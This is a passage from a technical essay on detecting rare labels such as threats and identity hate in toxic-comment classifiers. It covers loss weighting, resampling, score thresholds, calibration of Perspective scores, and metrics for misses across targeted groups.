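Here *p*ₜ is the probability the model gives the correct answer, which is *p* for a threat and 1 − *p* for any other comment. With γ = 2, the setting that worked best for Lin and colleagues, the penalty shrinks to a hundredth of its original size when *p*ₜ is 0.9 but only to a quarter when *p*ₜ is 0.5. In the example, the total for the other comments falls from 1,599 to 0.16, while the total for the threats falls only to 891.

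Focal loss applies the same factor to every label. *Equalized Focal Loss for Dense Long-Tailed Object Detection* (2022) argues that it therefore can't correct for some categories being much rarer than others. Focal loss also weakens the penalty for a threat that the model gives only a moderate score. A threat scored at 0.6 keeps only 16% of its ordinary penalty, so training does less to raise its score further.

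Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric Loss For Multi-Label Classification*, address this by using different exponents for comments with and without the label:

- With the label: −(1 − *p*)^γ₊ ln(*p*)
- Without the label: −(*p*ₘ)^γ₋ ln(1 − *p*ₘ), where *p*ₘ = max(*p* − *m*, 0)

Setting γ₊ to 0 keeps the full penalty for threats. The margin *m* removes the penalty for harmless comments that score below it. The table compares the penalties for four invented comments, with focal loss's γ and γ₋ both set to 2 and a margin of 0.05.

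| Penalty | Harmless, score 0.01 | Harmless, score 0.6 | Threat, score 0.1 | Threat, score 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.010 | 0.92 | 2.30 | 0.51 |
| Class weights | 0.005 | 0.46 | 384 | 85 |
| Focal | 0.000001 | 0.33 | 1.87 | 0.08 |
| Asymmetric | 0 | 0.24 | 2.30 | 0.51 |

The increase in false positives shows up in the second column of scores. All three remedies reduce the penalty for a harmless comment that scores 0.6, so training lowers that score less.

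Asymmetric loss may also help with comments that annotators wrongly labelled harmless. When the model gives such a comment a score of 0.99, training pushes the score down only about a fifth as strongly as it would with the plain penalty. A coded attack that most annotators missed would then do less damage to training, provided the model had already learned to recognise it. However, training would also correct the model more weakly when it gives a truly harmless comment a similar score, because the loss depends only on the label and the score.

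Ben-Baruch and colleagues tested their method on a standard collection of photographs. Mean average precision across labels was 84.0% with the plain penalty, 85.1% with focal loss and 86.6% with asymmetric loss. This measure does not depend on a threshold, so the gain suggests that the model learned better features and did more than shift its scores upwards. It is less clear whether the same holds for threats and identity hate, because hateful comments are often harder to label than objects in a photograph.

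The few comparisons on text show small differences. *MUTEX* (2026), which marks toxic words in Urdu, reached an F1 of 60.0% with class weights and 59.4% with focal loss. But its data was far less imbalanced than the data for threats, with harmless words making up only 72%. Mohammad found that class weights raised BERT's overall F1 on the Wikipedia data from 77.4% to 81.2%. A better average doesn't mean that the rarest label has improved, however. The lowest F1 for any class was still 18.2%, and it was zero for a weighted LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence.

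Lin and colleagues also suggest starting the model with a low score for the rare class, such as 0.01, so that the common class doesn't dominate early training. This makes training more stable and doesn't necessarily add false positives, but it mostly just removes the need for the model to learn that threats are rare.

### Changing the examples

Developers can also leave the penalty unchanged and repeat threats in the training data. *Ustnlp16 at SemEval-2025 Task 9* (2025) describes a system for a different classification task that repeats examples from each rare class until the class reaches a chosen percentage of the largest class's size. With a target of 50%, this rule would make each threat in the Wikipedia data appear about 16 times. That has much the same effect as multiplying its penalty by 16, including the extra false positives. The training data would still contain only 478 different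 threats, and the model may memorise their wording.

Repeating comments is especially awkward when they have several labels. Showing every threat ten times adds 4,302 copies to the data, 4,041 of them also labeled toxic. Ben-Baruch and colleagues reject resampling for multi-label data because it can't change the frequency of one label alone. In *Distribution-Balanced Loss for Multi-Label Classification in Long-Tailed Datasets*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2020) instead adjust the weights to account for labels that occur together.

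The opposite approach is to remove harmless comments, which *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) lists among the traditional remedies. Keeping one harmless comment for each threat would discard more than 99% of the harmless ones. The model would then train on very few innocent uses of "kill" and would probably flag many more such uses.

Synthetic examples are meant to add variety. A method called SMOTE creates new points between existing ones:

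new example = *e*ᵢ + λ(*e*ⱼ − *e*ᵢ)

The *e*'s are vectors for two similar examples of the rare class, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Mohammad applies SMOTE to vectors of toxic comments, and removing SMOTE lowers the model's overall F1 by only 0.009. SMOTE can't add a kind of threat missing from the data, because every new point lies between two known examples. If harmless comments also lie between those examples, the new point trains the model to flag them too.

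Other methods change the text itself. The system from SemEval-2025 swaps, inserts and deletes words at random and replaces some with synonyms. Random deletion can turn "You won't live to see tomorrow" into "You live to see tomorrow", which is no longer a threat but is still labeled as one, so the model trains on a false example. *Can We Achieve More with Less?* (2020) examines another method, translating comments into Spanish and back. A simple model trained on the additional comments treated the word "you" as being as toxic as some slurs, probably because "you" so often appears beside insults. Such a model would be more likely to flag harmless comments addressed to another person.

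Adding examples can also make training less stable. *TTLab at StanceEval-2026* (2026) compares added examples with class weights in a system that detects whether Arabic posts support or oppose something. Adding posts with no stance made the system worse at recognising such posts, and its results varied widely between runs. Class weights worked much better on topics where only about 5% or 10% of posts had no stance. The task differs from finding hate, but the imbalance is similar to that of the label "toxic" and much milder than that of "threat".

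### Results for each label

Mohammad's paper gives one of the most detailed recent comparisons on the Wikipedia labels. Its CoGate-LSTM compares each token's vector with a "toxic prototype", which starts as the average of 1,000 toxic comments, and reduces the influence of tokens whose vectors point in another direction. Training also uses SMOTE and a weighted focal loss. The table compares CoGate-LSTM's F1 scores with those of the paper's fine-tuned BERT and of Akresi's smaller BERT model, a free classifier trained with class weights and described in *lakresi/toxic-comment-moderator*.

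| Label | BERT (Mohammad) | CoGate-LSTM (Mohammad) | Small BERT (Akresi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Obscene | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Insult | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Severe toxic | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Identity hate | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Threat | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

All three models do worse on the three rare labels, but rarity can't be the whole reason. Severe-toxic comments are more than three times as common as threats, yet neither BERT model does better on them. "Severe toxic" is a matter of degree, so annotators have to decide where ordinary abuse ends, and giving the label extra weight in training doesn't make that boundary clearer.

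CoGate-LSTM's large gains are hard to trust because the paper's numbers conflict. It reports a macro-F1, the plain average of separate F1 scores, of 0.881. But the F1 scores for the six labels average 0.787, and even perfect scores on the three common labels would raise that to only 0.857. A more detailed breakdown shows that the 0.88 is the average of an F1 of 0.98 for non-toxic comments and 0.78 for toxic ones, so it doesn't include separate scores for the rare labels. The same breakdown gives a recall of 73% for toxic comments. Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.235 as the model's lowest F1 for any class, although the lowest in the table above is 0.68.

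The BERT scores may also be too low. Mohammad trained BERT for at most three rounds and acknowledges that more training might improve it. In 2018, van Aken and colleagues' individual models reached F1 scores between 0.67 and 0.74 on threats. Logistic regression on short sequences of characters was among the best, at 0.74, while Mohammad's logistic regression scored 0.08 on the same label. The two studies divided the data differently, but much of the gap is probably because van Aken and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each label. When a model's scores for a rare label are mostly far below 0.5, using one threshold for all labels can make it look as if the model has learned nothing about the rare one.

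Van Aken and colleagues also found that their models' predictions differed more for threats than for the other labels. The predictions of two of their neural networks had a correlation of 0.85 across all labels but only 0.65 for threats, although both networks had similar F1 scores. With so few examples of threats, each model probably learns different patterns. Combining models can therefore catch some threats that a single model misses, and van Aken and colleagues found this especially effective for rare classes.

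Akresi's results show that a classifier can rank comments well and still do poorly on rare labels. Akresi takes the model's ROC AUC of 0.987 as a sign that the low F1 scores come from a lack of data, not a weak model. But if that figure applied to threats, 1.3% of the other comments would outrank a typical threat. The data has 333 other comments for each threat, so about four false alarms would outrank a typical threat for each threat in the data. Akresi also appears to have chosen the thresholds on the same comments used to calculate the F1 scores, which makes the scores somewhat higher than they would be on new comments.

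A newer test in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (Kumar, 2026) found even worse results. A fine-tuned BERT had a macro-F1 of only 40.4%, although its micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all labels, was 73.6%. If BERT's F1 averaged about 74% on the three common labels, it would average only about 7% on the rare ones. However, Kumar chose the thresholds to maximise micro-F1, which favours common labels. The test also used just 1,500 comments, which would normally include four or five threats.

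F1 also leaves the number of misses uncertain. An F1 of 0.51 is compatible with any recall from 34%, if every flagged comment is a threat, to 100%, if only about a third are. Mohammad does give recall by label for a plain LSTM without the special gate:

| Label | Comments in the test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3,056 | 61% | 91% |
| Obscene | 1,715 | 62% | 92% |
| Insult | 1,614 | 52% | 84% |
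| Identity hate | 294 | 14% | 71% |
| Threat | 74 | 11% | 38% |

This model found about 41 of the 294 identity-hate comments and 8 of the 74 threats. It is a weak model, so its miss rates of 86% and 89% are not typical of current classifiers. Even a better model would be hard to judge on so few threats. If its true recall were 50%, its measured recall on 74 threats could easily fall anywhere between 39% and 61%.

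## How score thresholds decide what is flagged

A classifier can rank hateful comments above harmless ones and still miss most of them. Suppose three hateful comments score 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, and three harmless ones score 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. The ranking is perfect, so the ROC AUC is 100%, but a site that flags comments at 0.5 misses all three hateful ones. A threshold of 0.33 would catch them with no false positives. More generally, *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that if a higher score always means a higher probability, some threshold on that score gives the best F1 any decision rule could reach.

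Hartmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 2025 audit when they ran Perspective on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written test set of hateful and harmless sentences. Perspective's ROC AUC was 82.9%, meaning it scored a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one about five times in six. Yet it missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones, probably at a threshold of 0.5, which the team used elsewhere in the audit. Amazon's service ranked the sentences slightly worse, with an ROC AUC of 79.2%, but it missed fewer of the hateful ones (51.9%) and flagged more of the harmless ones (7.2%).

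A lower threshold would have caught some of the hateful sentences Perspective missed. If the scores for hateful and harmless sentences each follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 10% of the harmless sentences would catch a little over half of the hateful ones. The rest score too low to separate from harmless sentences. For some tasks, the scores rank text so poorly that no threshold helps much. In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 for political incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

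### What a score of 0.8 means

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often comments are toxic, so that 80% of the comments scoring 0.8 are toxic. Calibration is separate from ranking, which ROC AUC measures. Dividing all of a calibrated classifier's scores by ten would leave its ROC AUC unchanged, but 80% of the comments scoring 0.08 would then be toxic.

Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman told VentureBeat in late 2021 that Perspective's scores "already represent probabilities". However, in the evenly split set that Jigsaw used to normalise them, a score of 0.8 means that toxic comments outnumber harmless ones four to one. In a real forum, where a share π of comments is toxic, a score *s* corresponds to

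probability = *s*π / (*s*π + (1 − *s*)(1 − π))

A comment that scores 0.8 has a 31% chance of being toxic if 10% of the forum's comments are toxic, and a 4% chance if 1% are.

The formula works only if the forum's toxic and harmless comments resemble those in Jigsaw's set. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), a paper on using classifier scores to estimate how common something is, points out that they may differ, because Perspective was trained on comments from sites such as Wikipedia and *The New York Times*.

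Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, checked Perspective's scores against human judgement. They collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates before the UK's 2017 general election and sampled 1,000, taking 50 from each twentieth of the score range. Five trained annotators judged every sampled tweet. The ROC AUC was 89.9%, but a score of about 0.7 meant only a 20% chance that most annotators would call the tweet toxic. The formula above also gives about 20% for that score on a forum where about 10% of comments are toxic.

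The team then fitted a curve that converts Perspective's scores into the observed frequency of toxic tweets. On tweets left out of the fitting, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome fell from 0.25 to 0.06. The conversion doesn't improve the ranking, but it lets a moderator see how likely a tweet at a given threshold is to be toxic. The curve also depends on the annotator. One annotator found 12 toxic tweets in the sample and another found 103, although every annotator's curve lay well below Perspective's scores.

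On ToxiGen, Perspective's scores were probably wrong in the other direction. Half of ToxiGen's sentences are hateful, the same proportion Jigsaw used for normalising. If the threshold was 0.5, 43% of the sentences below it were hateful, so calibrated scores below the threshold would have averaged 0.43, and nearly all of them would have had to be just under 0.5. Perspective more likely scored many hateful sentences far too low. If so, no single correction would fix its scores for both election tweets and ToxiGen.

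The same threshold can also flag different text after the provider replaces the model. Vidgen and colleagues understood Jigsaw's normalisation as mainly a way to keep the 0.8 threshold useful through such updates. But labels still changed when researchers rescored *RealToxicityPrompts*, a collection of text openings for testing language models, with a later version of Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues report in their review that about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way.

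### What happens to 100,000 comments

Suppose a site receives 100,000 comments, of which 700 (0.7%) are hateful. Its classifier has a recall of 60%, so it catches 420 hateful comments and misses 280. It also flags 1% of the 99,300 harmless comments, or 993. Only 420 of the 1,413 flagged comments are hateful, a precision of about 30%. On a test set that was half hateful, the same classifier would have a precision of 98%.

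A moderator who finds that seven out of ten flagged comments are harmless will want to raise the threshold. The table shows what would happen with an invented classifier whose ROC AUC is 97%. Its raw scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for hateful comments and one for harmless ones, and the site converts these scores into calibrated probabilities.

| Threshold | Hateful, caught | Hateful, missed | False positives | Precision | F1 |
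|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 567 | 133 | 4,408 | 11% | 20% |
| 0.09 | 420 | 280 | 993 | 30% | 40% |
| 0.23 | 303 | 397 | 297 | 50% | 47% |
| 0.50 | 185 | 515 | 66 | 74% | 39% |

Raising the threshold from 0.09 to 0.23 avoids flagging about six harmless comments for each additional hateful comment missed, but raising it from 0.23 to 0.50 avoids flagging only two. At 0.50, which may look like a neutral choice, the site misses 74% of the hateful comments even though the classifier is excellent at ranking comments.

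The moderator sees every false positive in the queue but sees a miss only if someone reports it. Someone who adjusts the threshold based on the queue will therefore tend to raise it.

### Weighing a miss against a false positive

A site can instead choose the threshold by deciding how bad each error is. Take a comment with a calibrated probability *p* of being hateful. Flagging it has an average cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false positive, and leaving it up has an average cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. The two are equal when *p* reaches

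t = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

Above *t*, flagging does less expected harm than not flagging. If a site considers a miss nine times as bad as a false positive, *t* is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, which is close to the second row of the table. A threshold of 0.5 implies the two errors are equally bad, and a threshold of 0.9 implies a false positive is nine times as bad as a miss.

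The weight a site gives each error depends on what it does with flagged comments. Suppose it gives a missed toxic comment a weight of 50 and a moderator's time checking a harmless comment a weight of 1. The threshold for sending comments to a moderator is then 1/51, or about 0.02. If deleting a harmless comment without review has a weight of 25, the threshold for automatic deletion is 25/75, or about 0.33. A site that does both needs two thresholds for the same label.

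These numbers don't apply directly to Perspective's scores, because the rule needs real probabilities. In a forum where 0.7% of comments deserve the label, a normalised score of 0.94 corresponds to a probability of 0.1, so a site with a high Perspective threshold may still care a good deal about misses. But the conversion fails for hateful comments that Perspective scores too low, as it probably did on ToxiGen, and a threshold of 0.94 would miss even more of those comments than 0.5 did.

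### Why 0.5 is too high for a rare label

Developers often skip the question of costs and choose the threshold with the highest F1. For calibrated scores, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that this threshold is exactly half the best achievable F1. One can see why by writing F1 as

F1 = 2 × hateful comments caught / (comments flagged + hateful comments in total)

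F1 is twice the number of hateful comments flagged, divided by the number of comments flagged plus the total number of hateful comments. That total is fixed, so flagging one more comment that has probability *p* of being hateful adds 2*p* to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2*p* is larger than the current F1, so a classifier maximizes F1 by flagging comments until *p* falls to half of F1.

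F1 can't exceed 1, so the best threshold can't exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only for a perfect classifier. The invented classifier has a best F1 of 47%, which puts its best threshold at 0.23. Using 0.5 instead lowers F1 to 39% and adds 118 misses.

Rare labels need lower thresholds because rarity itself lowers F1. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) writes F1 in terms of prevalence π, recall *r* and false positive rate *q*:

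F1 = 2π*r* / (π(1 + *r*) + (1 − π)*q*)

A classifier with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 1% has an F1 of 40% when 0.7% of comments are hateful and 71% when 10% are. At the 10% rate, the best threshold for F1 is at least 0.35.

*Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) reports the effect of threshold tuning on an artificial dataset of 100,000 points, about 2% of them positive. Tuning raised the best F1 from 58.0% to 67.5%, the highest possible.

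However, the F1 threshold does not depend on how much harm each error does. It also falls as the classifier gets worse, so a poor classifier flags more. If the scores carry no information, F1 is highest when the site flags everything. Lipton and colleagues saw this when they assigned 26,853 subject terms to biomedical articles. They set each term's threshold to maximise its F1, and the system assigned "Platypus" to more than a third of the test articles. A developer who tuned a useless threat classifier this way would flag huge numbers of harmless comments as threats. Under the cost rule, the same classifier would give every comment a probability of about 0.003 and normally flag none of them.

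### A threshold for each label

Labels differ in both their best F1 and the harm done by missing them, so they need different thresholds. Akresi's small BERT model had an F1 of 0.84 for "toxic" and 0.56 for "threat". If those were the best possible values and the scores were calibrated, the thresholds that maximise F1 would be half those values, 0.42 and 0.28. If a missed threat does more harm than a missed insult, that also favours a lower threshold for threats.

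Choosing thresholds to maximise micro-F1 gives every label the same threshold, half the micro-F1. With a micro-F1 of 74%, that threshold is 0.37, which is too high for a label whose own best F1 is 0.56 and whose threshold should therefore be 0.28. Lipton and colleagues show that for a rare label with uninformative scores, micro-F1 is highest when the system never assigns the label.

Setting a separate threshold for each label is hard because rare labels have few examples to tune on. A developer who sets aside a tenth of the Wikipedia training comments gets about 48 threats. Moving the threshold past the score of one threat changes the measured recall by two percentage points.

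Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one makes this worse, because the threshold that performs best does so partly by luck. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse and analyze an extreme case in which the scores carry no information. Flagging everything is then the best choice for F1, but a threshold that flags only the top-scoring comment looks better if that comment happens to have the label. This can happen in any sample smaller than (1 − *b*)/*b*² comments, where *b* is the share that has the label. For threats on Wikipedia, that limit is about 111,000 comments. Real classifiers' scores are informative, so they need less data, but a few dozen threats are still a weak basis for choosing a threshold.

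Vidgen and colleagues sampled evenly across the score range, which makes better use of annotators' time than random sampling. A random sample of 1,000 comments from the example would contain about seven hateful ones, too few to fit a curve. They found that additional annotations helped less as the total approached 1,000, and that the curve was least certain where annotators disagreed most, at scores of roughly 0.5 to 0.8. They suggest concentrating further work in that range.

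That advice suits someone measuring how much abuse a politician receives, but it works poorly for finding missed hate, because the misses are spread thinly among a huge number of low-scoring comments. In the example, 133 of the 95,025 comments that score below 0.02 are hateful. A sample of 50 comments from that group would contain no hateful ones 93% of the time, and the annotators could easily conclude that the whole group had none.

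### What providers recommend and what users choose

Jigsaw recommended a threshold of 0.8 for Perspective's toxicity score, according to Vidgen and colleagues. In 2021, Jigsaw told VentureBeat that most users, including *The New York Times*, chose thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, and that it was trying to reduce false positives at those high thresholds. The article doesn't mention a similar goal for false negatives.

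The choice of threshold within that range matters a lot for people who receive few messages. Ivan Lewis, a candidate in the UK study, received about 3,700 tweets during the campaign. Ten scored above 0.7, but only two scored above 0.8.

*Discourse Google Perspective API* suggests different thresholds for different actions. Forum owners can set a threshold of about 0.9 for flagging a post to moderators and about 0.85 for warning an author before they post, since a mistaken warning does less damage. For the severe-toxicity score, the page describes 0.7 as reasonable because that model is less sensitive to friendly swearing. All three thresholds are high, and the page gives no miss rate for any of them.

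Researchers usually set the threshold for the toxicity score between 0.5 and 0.7, according to Nogara, Pierri and colleagues in *Toxic Bias* (2023), though they also describe a study of ethnic insults on YouTube that counted only comments with an identity-attack score above 0.9. Hartmann and colleagues complain in their 2026 review that many papers don't report their threshold. They add that the published guidance came from tests on particular collections of text, so a threshold that worked there may not work elsewhere.

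Hartmann and colleagues found in their 2025 audit that Perspective came with some advice on interpreting scores, such as the difference between 0.7 and 0.9, while most of the other services left that to the customer. Google tells customers of its separate Natural Language service not to rely on the scores for accuracy. OpenAI recommends splitting long texts into pieces of under 2,000 characters but doesn't explain what to do when only one piece gets a high score.

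### The case for high thresholds and the case for low ones

The free-expression argument for a high threshold is that a low one removes many harmless comments. At 0.09, a site that deletes flagged comments automatically would remove 993 harmless comments to catch 420 hateful ones. The people whose comments are wrongly removed often belong to the groups the filter is meant to protect, because classifiers tend to flag reclaimed slurs and replies that argue against hate. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which wrongful removal of content about disability led people to censor themselves and withdraw from platforms. A low threshold also applies the standards of the most easily offended readers to everyone else.

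Supporters of low thresholds can reply that missed hate silences people too. Rieder and Skop point out that moderation, which looks like exclusion if one thinks of the deleted comment, looks like inclusion if one thinks of the people whom abuse would otherwise drive out. A false positive usually affects one author, who loses a comment, though repeated flags can lead to a ban, whereas a missed attack on Muslims stays visible to every Muslim who reads the page.

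The free-expression argument is much weaker against human review than against automatic deletion. A site could immediately hide comments that score 0.50 or more and send all comments that score 0.02 or more to moderators, who would restore any harmless ones that had been hidden. In the example, moderators would read 4,975 comments, taking about 41 hours at half a minute each. If they judged every comment correctly, the site would catch 567 of the 700 hateful comments without permanently removing any harmless ones.

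Real moderators would do worse, partly because people tend to trust a computer's output, which Hartmann and colleagues call automation bias. Many small sites also couldn't spare the 41 hours. As the threshold drops further, moderators find fewer hateful comments for the same work. To catch just half of the remaining 133, they would have to read more than 10,000 harmless comments.

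## How misses are measured by label and by targeted group

A site can weigh misses against false positives only if it knows how many comments it misses, and the figures developers quote most often don't show that. A program that always answers "no threat" on the Wikipedia training data is right 99.7% of the time, by Cho and colleagues' count of threats. Averaging accuracy over the six labels hardly helps, since a program that never flags anything would still score 96.3% because only 3.7% of the yes-or-no decisions should be "yes".

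*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) shows the same problem with a deliberately crude filter that removes any Civil Comments post containing one of ten words typical of toxic comments. About 100,000 of the 1.7 million comments in the data are toxic. The filter removes 57,000 comments, of which about 33,000 are toxic, so its recall is only 33%. Its accuracy is nearly 95%, but a filter that did nothing would be 94% accurate. The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation, and a platform with this filter could report the 95%. Wei and colleagues argue that the law should be interpreted as requiring precision and recall.

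ROC AUC doesn't reward a program for never flagging anything, but it doesn't measure performance at a particular threshold. Hanu's *Detoxify*, the documentation for Unitary's free classifier, reports a mean ROC AUC of 98.64% over the six Wikipedia labels, close to the competition's winning 98.86%. Neither score shows how many threats the classifier flags at a threshold of 0.5. A mean can also hide a weak label, since five labels at 99.5% and one at 94.3% average 98.6%.

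Perspective's results on Civil Comments show that accuracy can be high for a rare label even when recall is low. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, collected Perspective's scores for 448,000 of these comments in November 2022. The paper reports results only for toxicity, but a script on the code site of Community Data Science, a research group, includes notes on the other labels. The notes list an accuracy of 97% and an F1 of about 0.5 for identity attack. With about 13,000 identity attacks in the data, these figures imply that Perspective missed roughly half of them at a threshold of 0.5.

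The script also miscalculates F1. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), but the code leaves out the division. This makes almost no difference for identity attack, where precision and recall add up to about 1. For toxicity, it probably explains why the paper reports an F1 of 0.79. With 92% accuracy and 11% of comments toxic, F1 can't exceed about 0.75, and the real value is probably near 0.63.

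### Recall for each label, and two ways to average it

For Mohammad's plain LSTM, recall ranged from 62% for "obscene" down to 11% for "threat". There are two common ways to reduce the recalls for its five labels to one number:

- The macro average is the plain mean of the five recalls: (61 + 62 + 52 + 14 + 11) / 5 = 40%.
- The micro average pools all the labels before dividing. The model found about 3,815 of the 6,753 labels it should have found, which is 56.5%.

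If the model had found no threats, the micro average would have dropped only to 56.4%, and the macro average to 38%. Neither average shows which label is failing, but the macro average is better at exposing misses on rare labels. It is less stable, though, because 74 threats affect it as much as 3,056 toxic comments do.

Average precision summarises how well a classifier ranks comments for one label. It is the average of the precision at each harmful comment when the comments are sorted by score. If ten comments include three threats, ranked first, third and sixth, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and their average is 0.72. The ROC AUC is 0.81, because the threat ranks higher in 17 of the 21 pairs of a threat and a harmless comment.

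Replacing each harmless comment with 100 copies that have the same score leaves the ROC AUC at 0.81, but the precisions become 1/1, 2/102 and 3/303, so average precision falls to 0.34. A moderator working down the list would now read 100 harmless comments between the first threat and the second. A classifier that scores comments at random has an ROC AUC of 0.5 however rare the label is, while its average precision is about equal to the label's prevalence, which is 0.003 for threats on Wikipedia.

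Another measure, label ranking loss, compares the scores of the labels within one comment. If each correct label is paired with each incorrect one, the loss is the share of pairs in which the incorrect label scores higher. The correct labels for the comment about the church were "toxic", "insult" and "identity hate". These had the three highest scores, so the comment's ranking loss is zero, even though the classifier missed the identity hate at a threshold of 0.5. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a ranking loss of only 0.07 but a macro average precision of 0.50 for a specialised model on one of its datasets.

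### Counting complete misses and label misses

An ordinary table of true against predicted classes puts each comment in a single cell. With several labels per comment, the cells overlap, so the table needs an extra column for comments that no label caught. Here is an invented example:

| True label | Comments | Flagged toxic | Flagged insult | Flagged identity hate | Flagged threat | Not flagged at all |
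|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity hate | 100 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 2 | 15 |
| Threat | 40 | 26 | 10 | 4 | 18 | 12 |

The last column gives the complete misses. Label misses are the comments left after subtracting the complete misses and the correctly labelled comments:

- Identity hate: 100 − 60 − 15 = 25 label misses
- Threat: 40 − 18 − 12 = 10 label misses

Recall for threats is 45%, the label-miss rate is 25% and the complete-miss rate is 30%. The three always add up to 100%.

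Readers can't calculate these rates from the recall for each label, because recall doesn't show which comments were caught under more than one label. If a paper reported only that its classifier flagged 80% of identity-hate comments as toxic and 60% as identity hate, the complete-miss rate could be anything from 0% to 20%. Researchers have to publish the predictions for each comment or count the unflagged comments themselves.

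### Comparing misses across targeted groups

The simplest comparison is the miss rate for each group, which Hartmann and colleagues use in their 2025 audit. This rate has to be a share of the toxic comments about the group. Reichert and colleagues report "false negative rates" of 0.08 for comments that mention an identity and 0.03 for other comments, but these seem to be shares of all comments in each set. A classifier that missed only 8% of toxic comments would have had a much higher ROC AUC than the 0.76 they report for their best model. Toxicity was more than twice as common among comments mentioning an identity, which would explain most of the gap between the two rates.

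The 2022 survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* lists false negative equality difference, which adds up the gaps between each group's miss rate and the overall rate. If the overall rate is 30% and three groups have rates of 50%, 30% and 20%, the result is 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.3. Rates of 10%, 30% and 40% would also give 0.3, so the sum doesn't show whether any group is badly protected. The sum also changes with the classifier's threshold.

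Borkan and colleagues designed measures that don't depend on a threshold. Three of them are ROC AUCs, each calculated on a different set of comments. "Background" comments are those that don't mention the group.

| Measure | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | A low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the group | Mention the group | Confusion within the group |
| BPSN AUC | Background | Mention the group | False positives |
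| BNSP AUC | Mention the group | Background | Misses |

BNSP stands for "background negative, subgroup positive". Suppose three toxic comments that mention Muslims score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four harmless background comments score 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The toxic comment scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible toxic-harmless pairs, so the BNSP AUC is 11/12, or 92%. In the remaining pair, the toxic comment scores 0.3 and the harmless one scores 0.4, so any threshold low enough to catch the toxic comment would also flag the harmless one.

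A high BNSP AUC doesn't rule out misses, however, because like any ROC AUC it ignores the threshold. Borkan and colleagues' positive average equality gap can reveal that a group's scores are too low, because it compares toxic comments about the group with toxic comments that don't mention it:

gap = 1/2 − (chance that a toxic background comment outscores a toxic comment mentioning the group)

The gap ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and a negative value means toxic comments about the group tend to score lower than toxic background comments. If every toxic comment about the group scored below 0.5 and every toxic background comment scored above 0.6, the gap would be −0.5.

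Borkan and colleagues first tested Perspective on simple template sentences. The BNSP AUC was at least 94% even for the 20 identity terms with the worst results, and the researchers concluded that such errors were rare. On real comments, the positive gap tended to be negative, so toxic comments that mentioned a group often scored somewhat lower than other toxic comments.

These figures are based on which groups annotators said a comment mentioned, not which groups it attacked. A toxic comment that mentions Muslims may be insulting a politician who defended them. A coded attack on a group is missing from that group's results if annotators didn't connect it with the group. Calculating the measures from identity-attack labels would solve the first problem but not the second.

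Jigsaw's second competition combined the three AUCs for all groups with the overall ROC AUC into one score, using what Unitary describes as a "generalised mean" across groups. Detoxify scored 93.6%, but the score mixes misses with false positives, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier detects toxic comments about any one group.

An older measure, pinned AUC, has a similar weakness. It is the ROC AUC on a set of comments, half from one group and half from the whole collection. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) shows that pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs, including the BPSN and BNSP AUCs, and that the weights depend on how many of the group's comments are toxic.

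Randomly removing half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from a balanced test set raised pinned AUC for an early Perspective model from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model hadn't changed. The score rose because the removal reduced the weight of the BPSN AUC, on which the model did badly, from about 25% to 17%. Real data is rarely balanced. In Civil Comments, 28% of the comments mentioning gay people are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments.

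### Margins of error with few harmful comments

Even the right measure is unreliable if the test contains few harmful comments. A 20% split of the Wikipedia training data has about 96 threats. If a classifier catches half of them, the 95% margin of error on its recall is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 96) = 0.10

so the true recall could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. Halving the margin takes four times as many threats:

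| Threats in the test | Margin at 50% recall | Comments needed at Wikipedia's rate of threats |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | ±20 points | 8,000 |
| 96 | ±10 points | 32,000 |
| 384 | ±5 points | 128,000 |
| 2,401 | ±2 points | 802,000 |

The Wikipedia data is probably enriched with abuse, so a sample from an ordinary comment section would need to be even larger. A model that found two of four threats in a test as small as Kumar's could have a true recall anywhere from about 15% to 85%.

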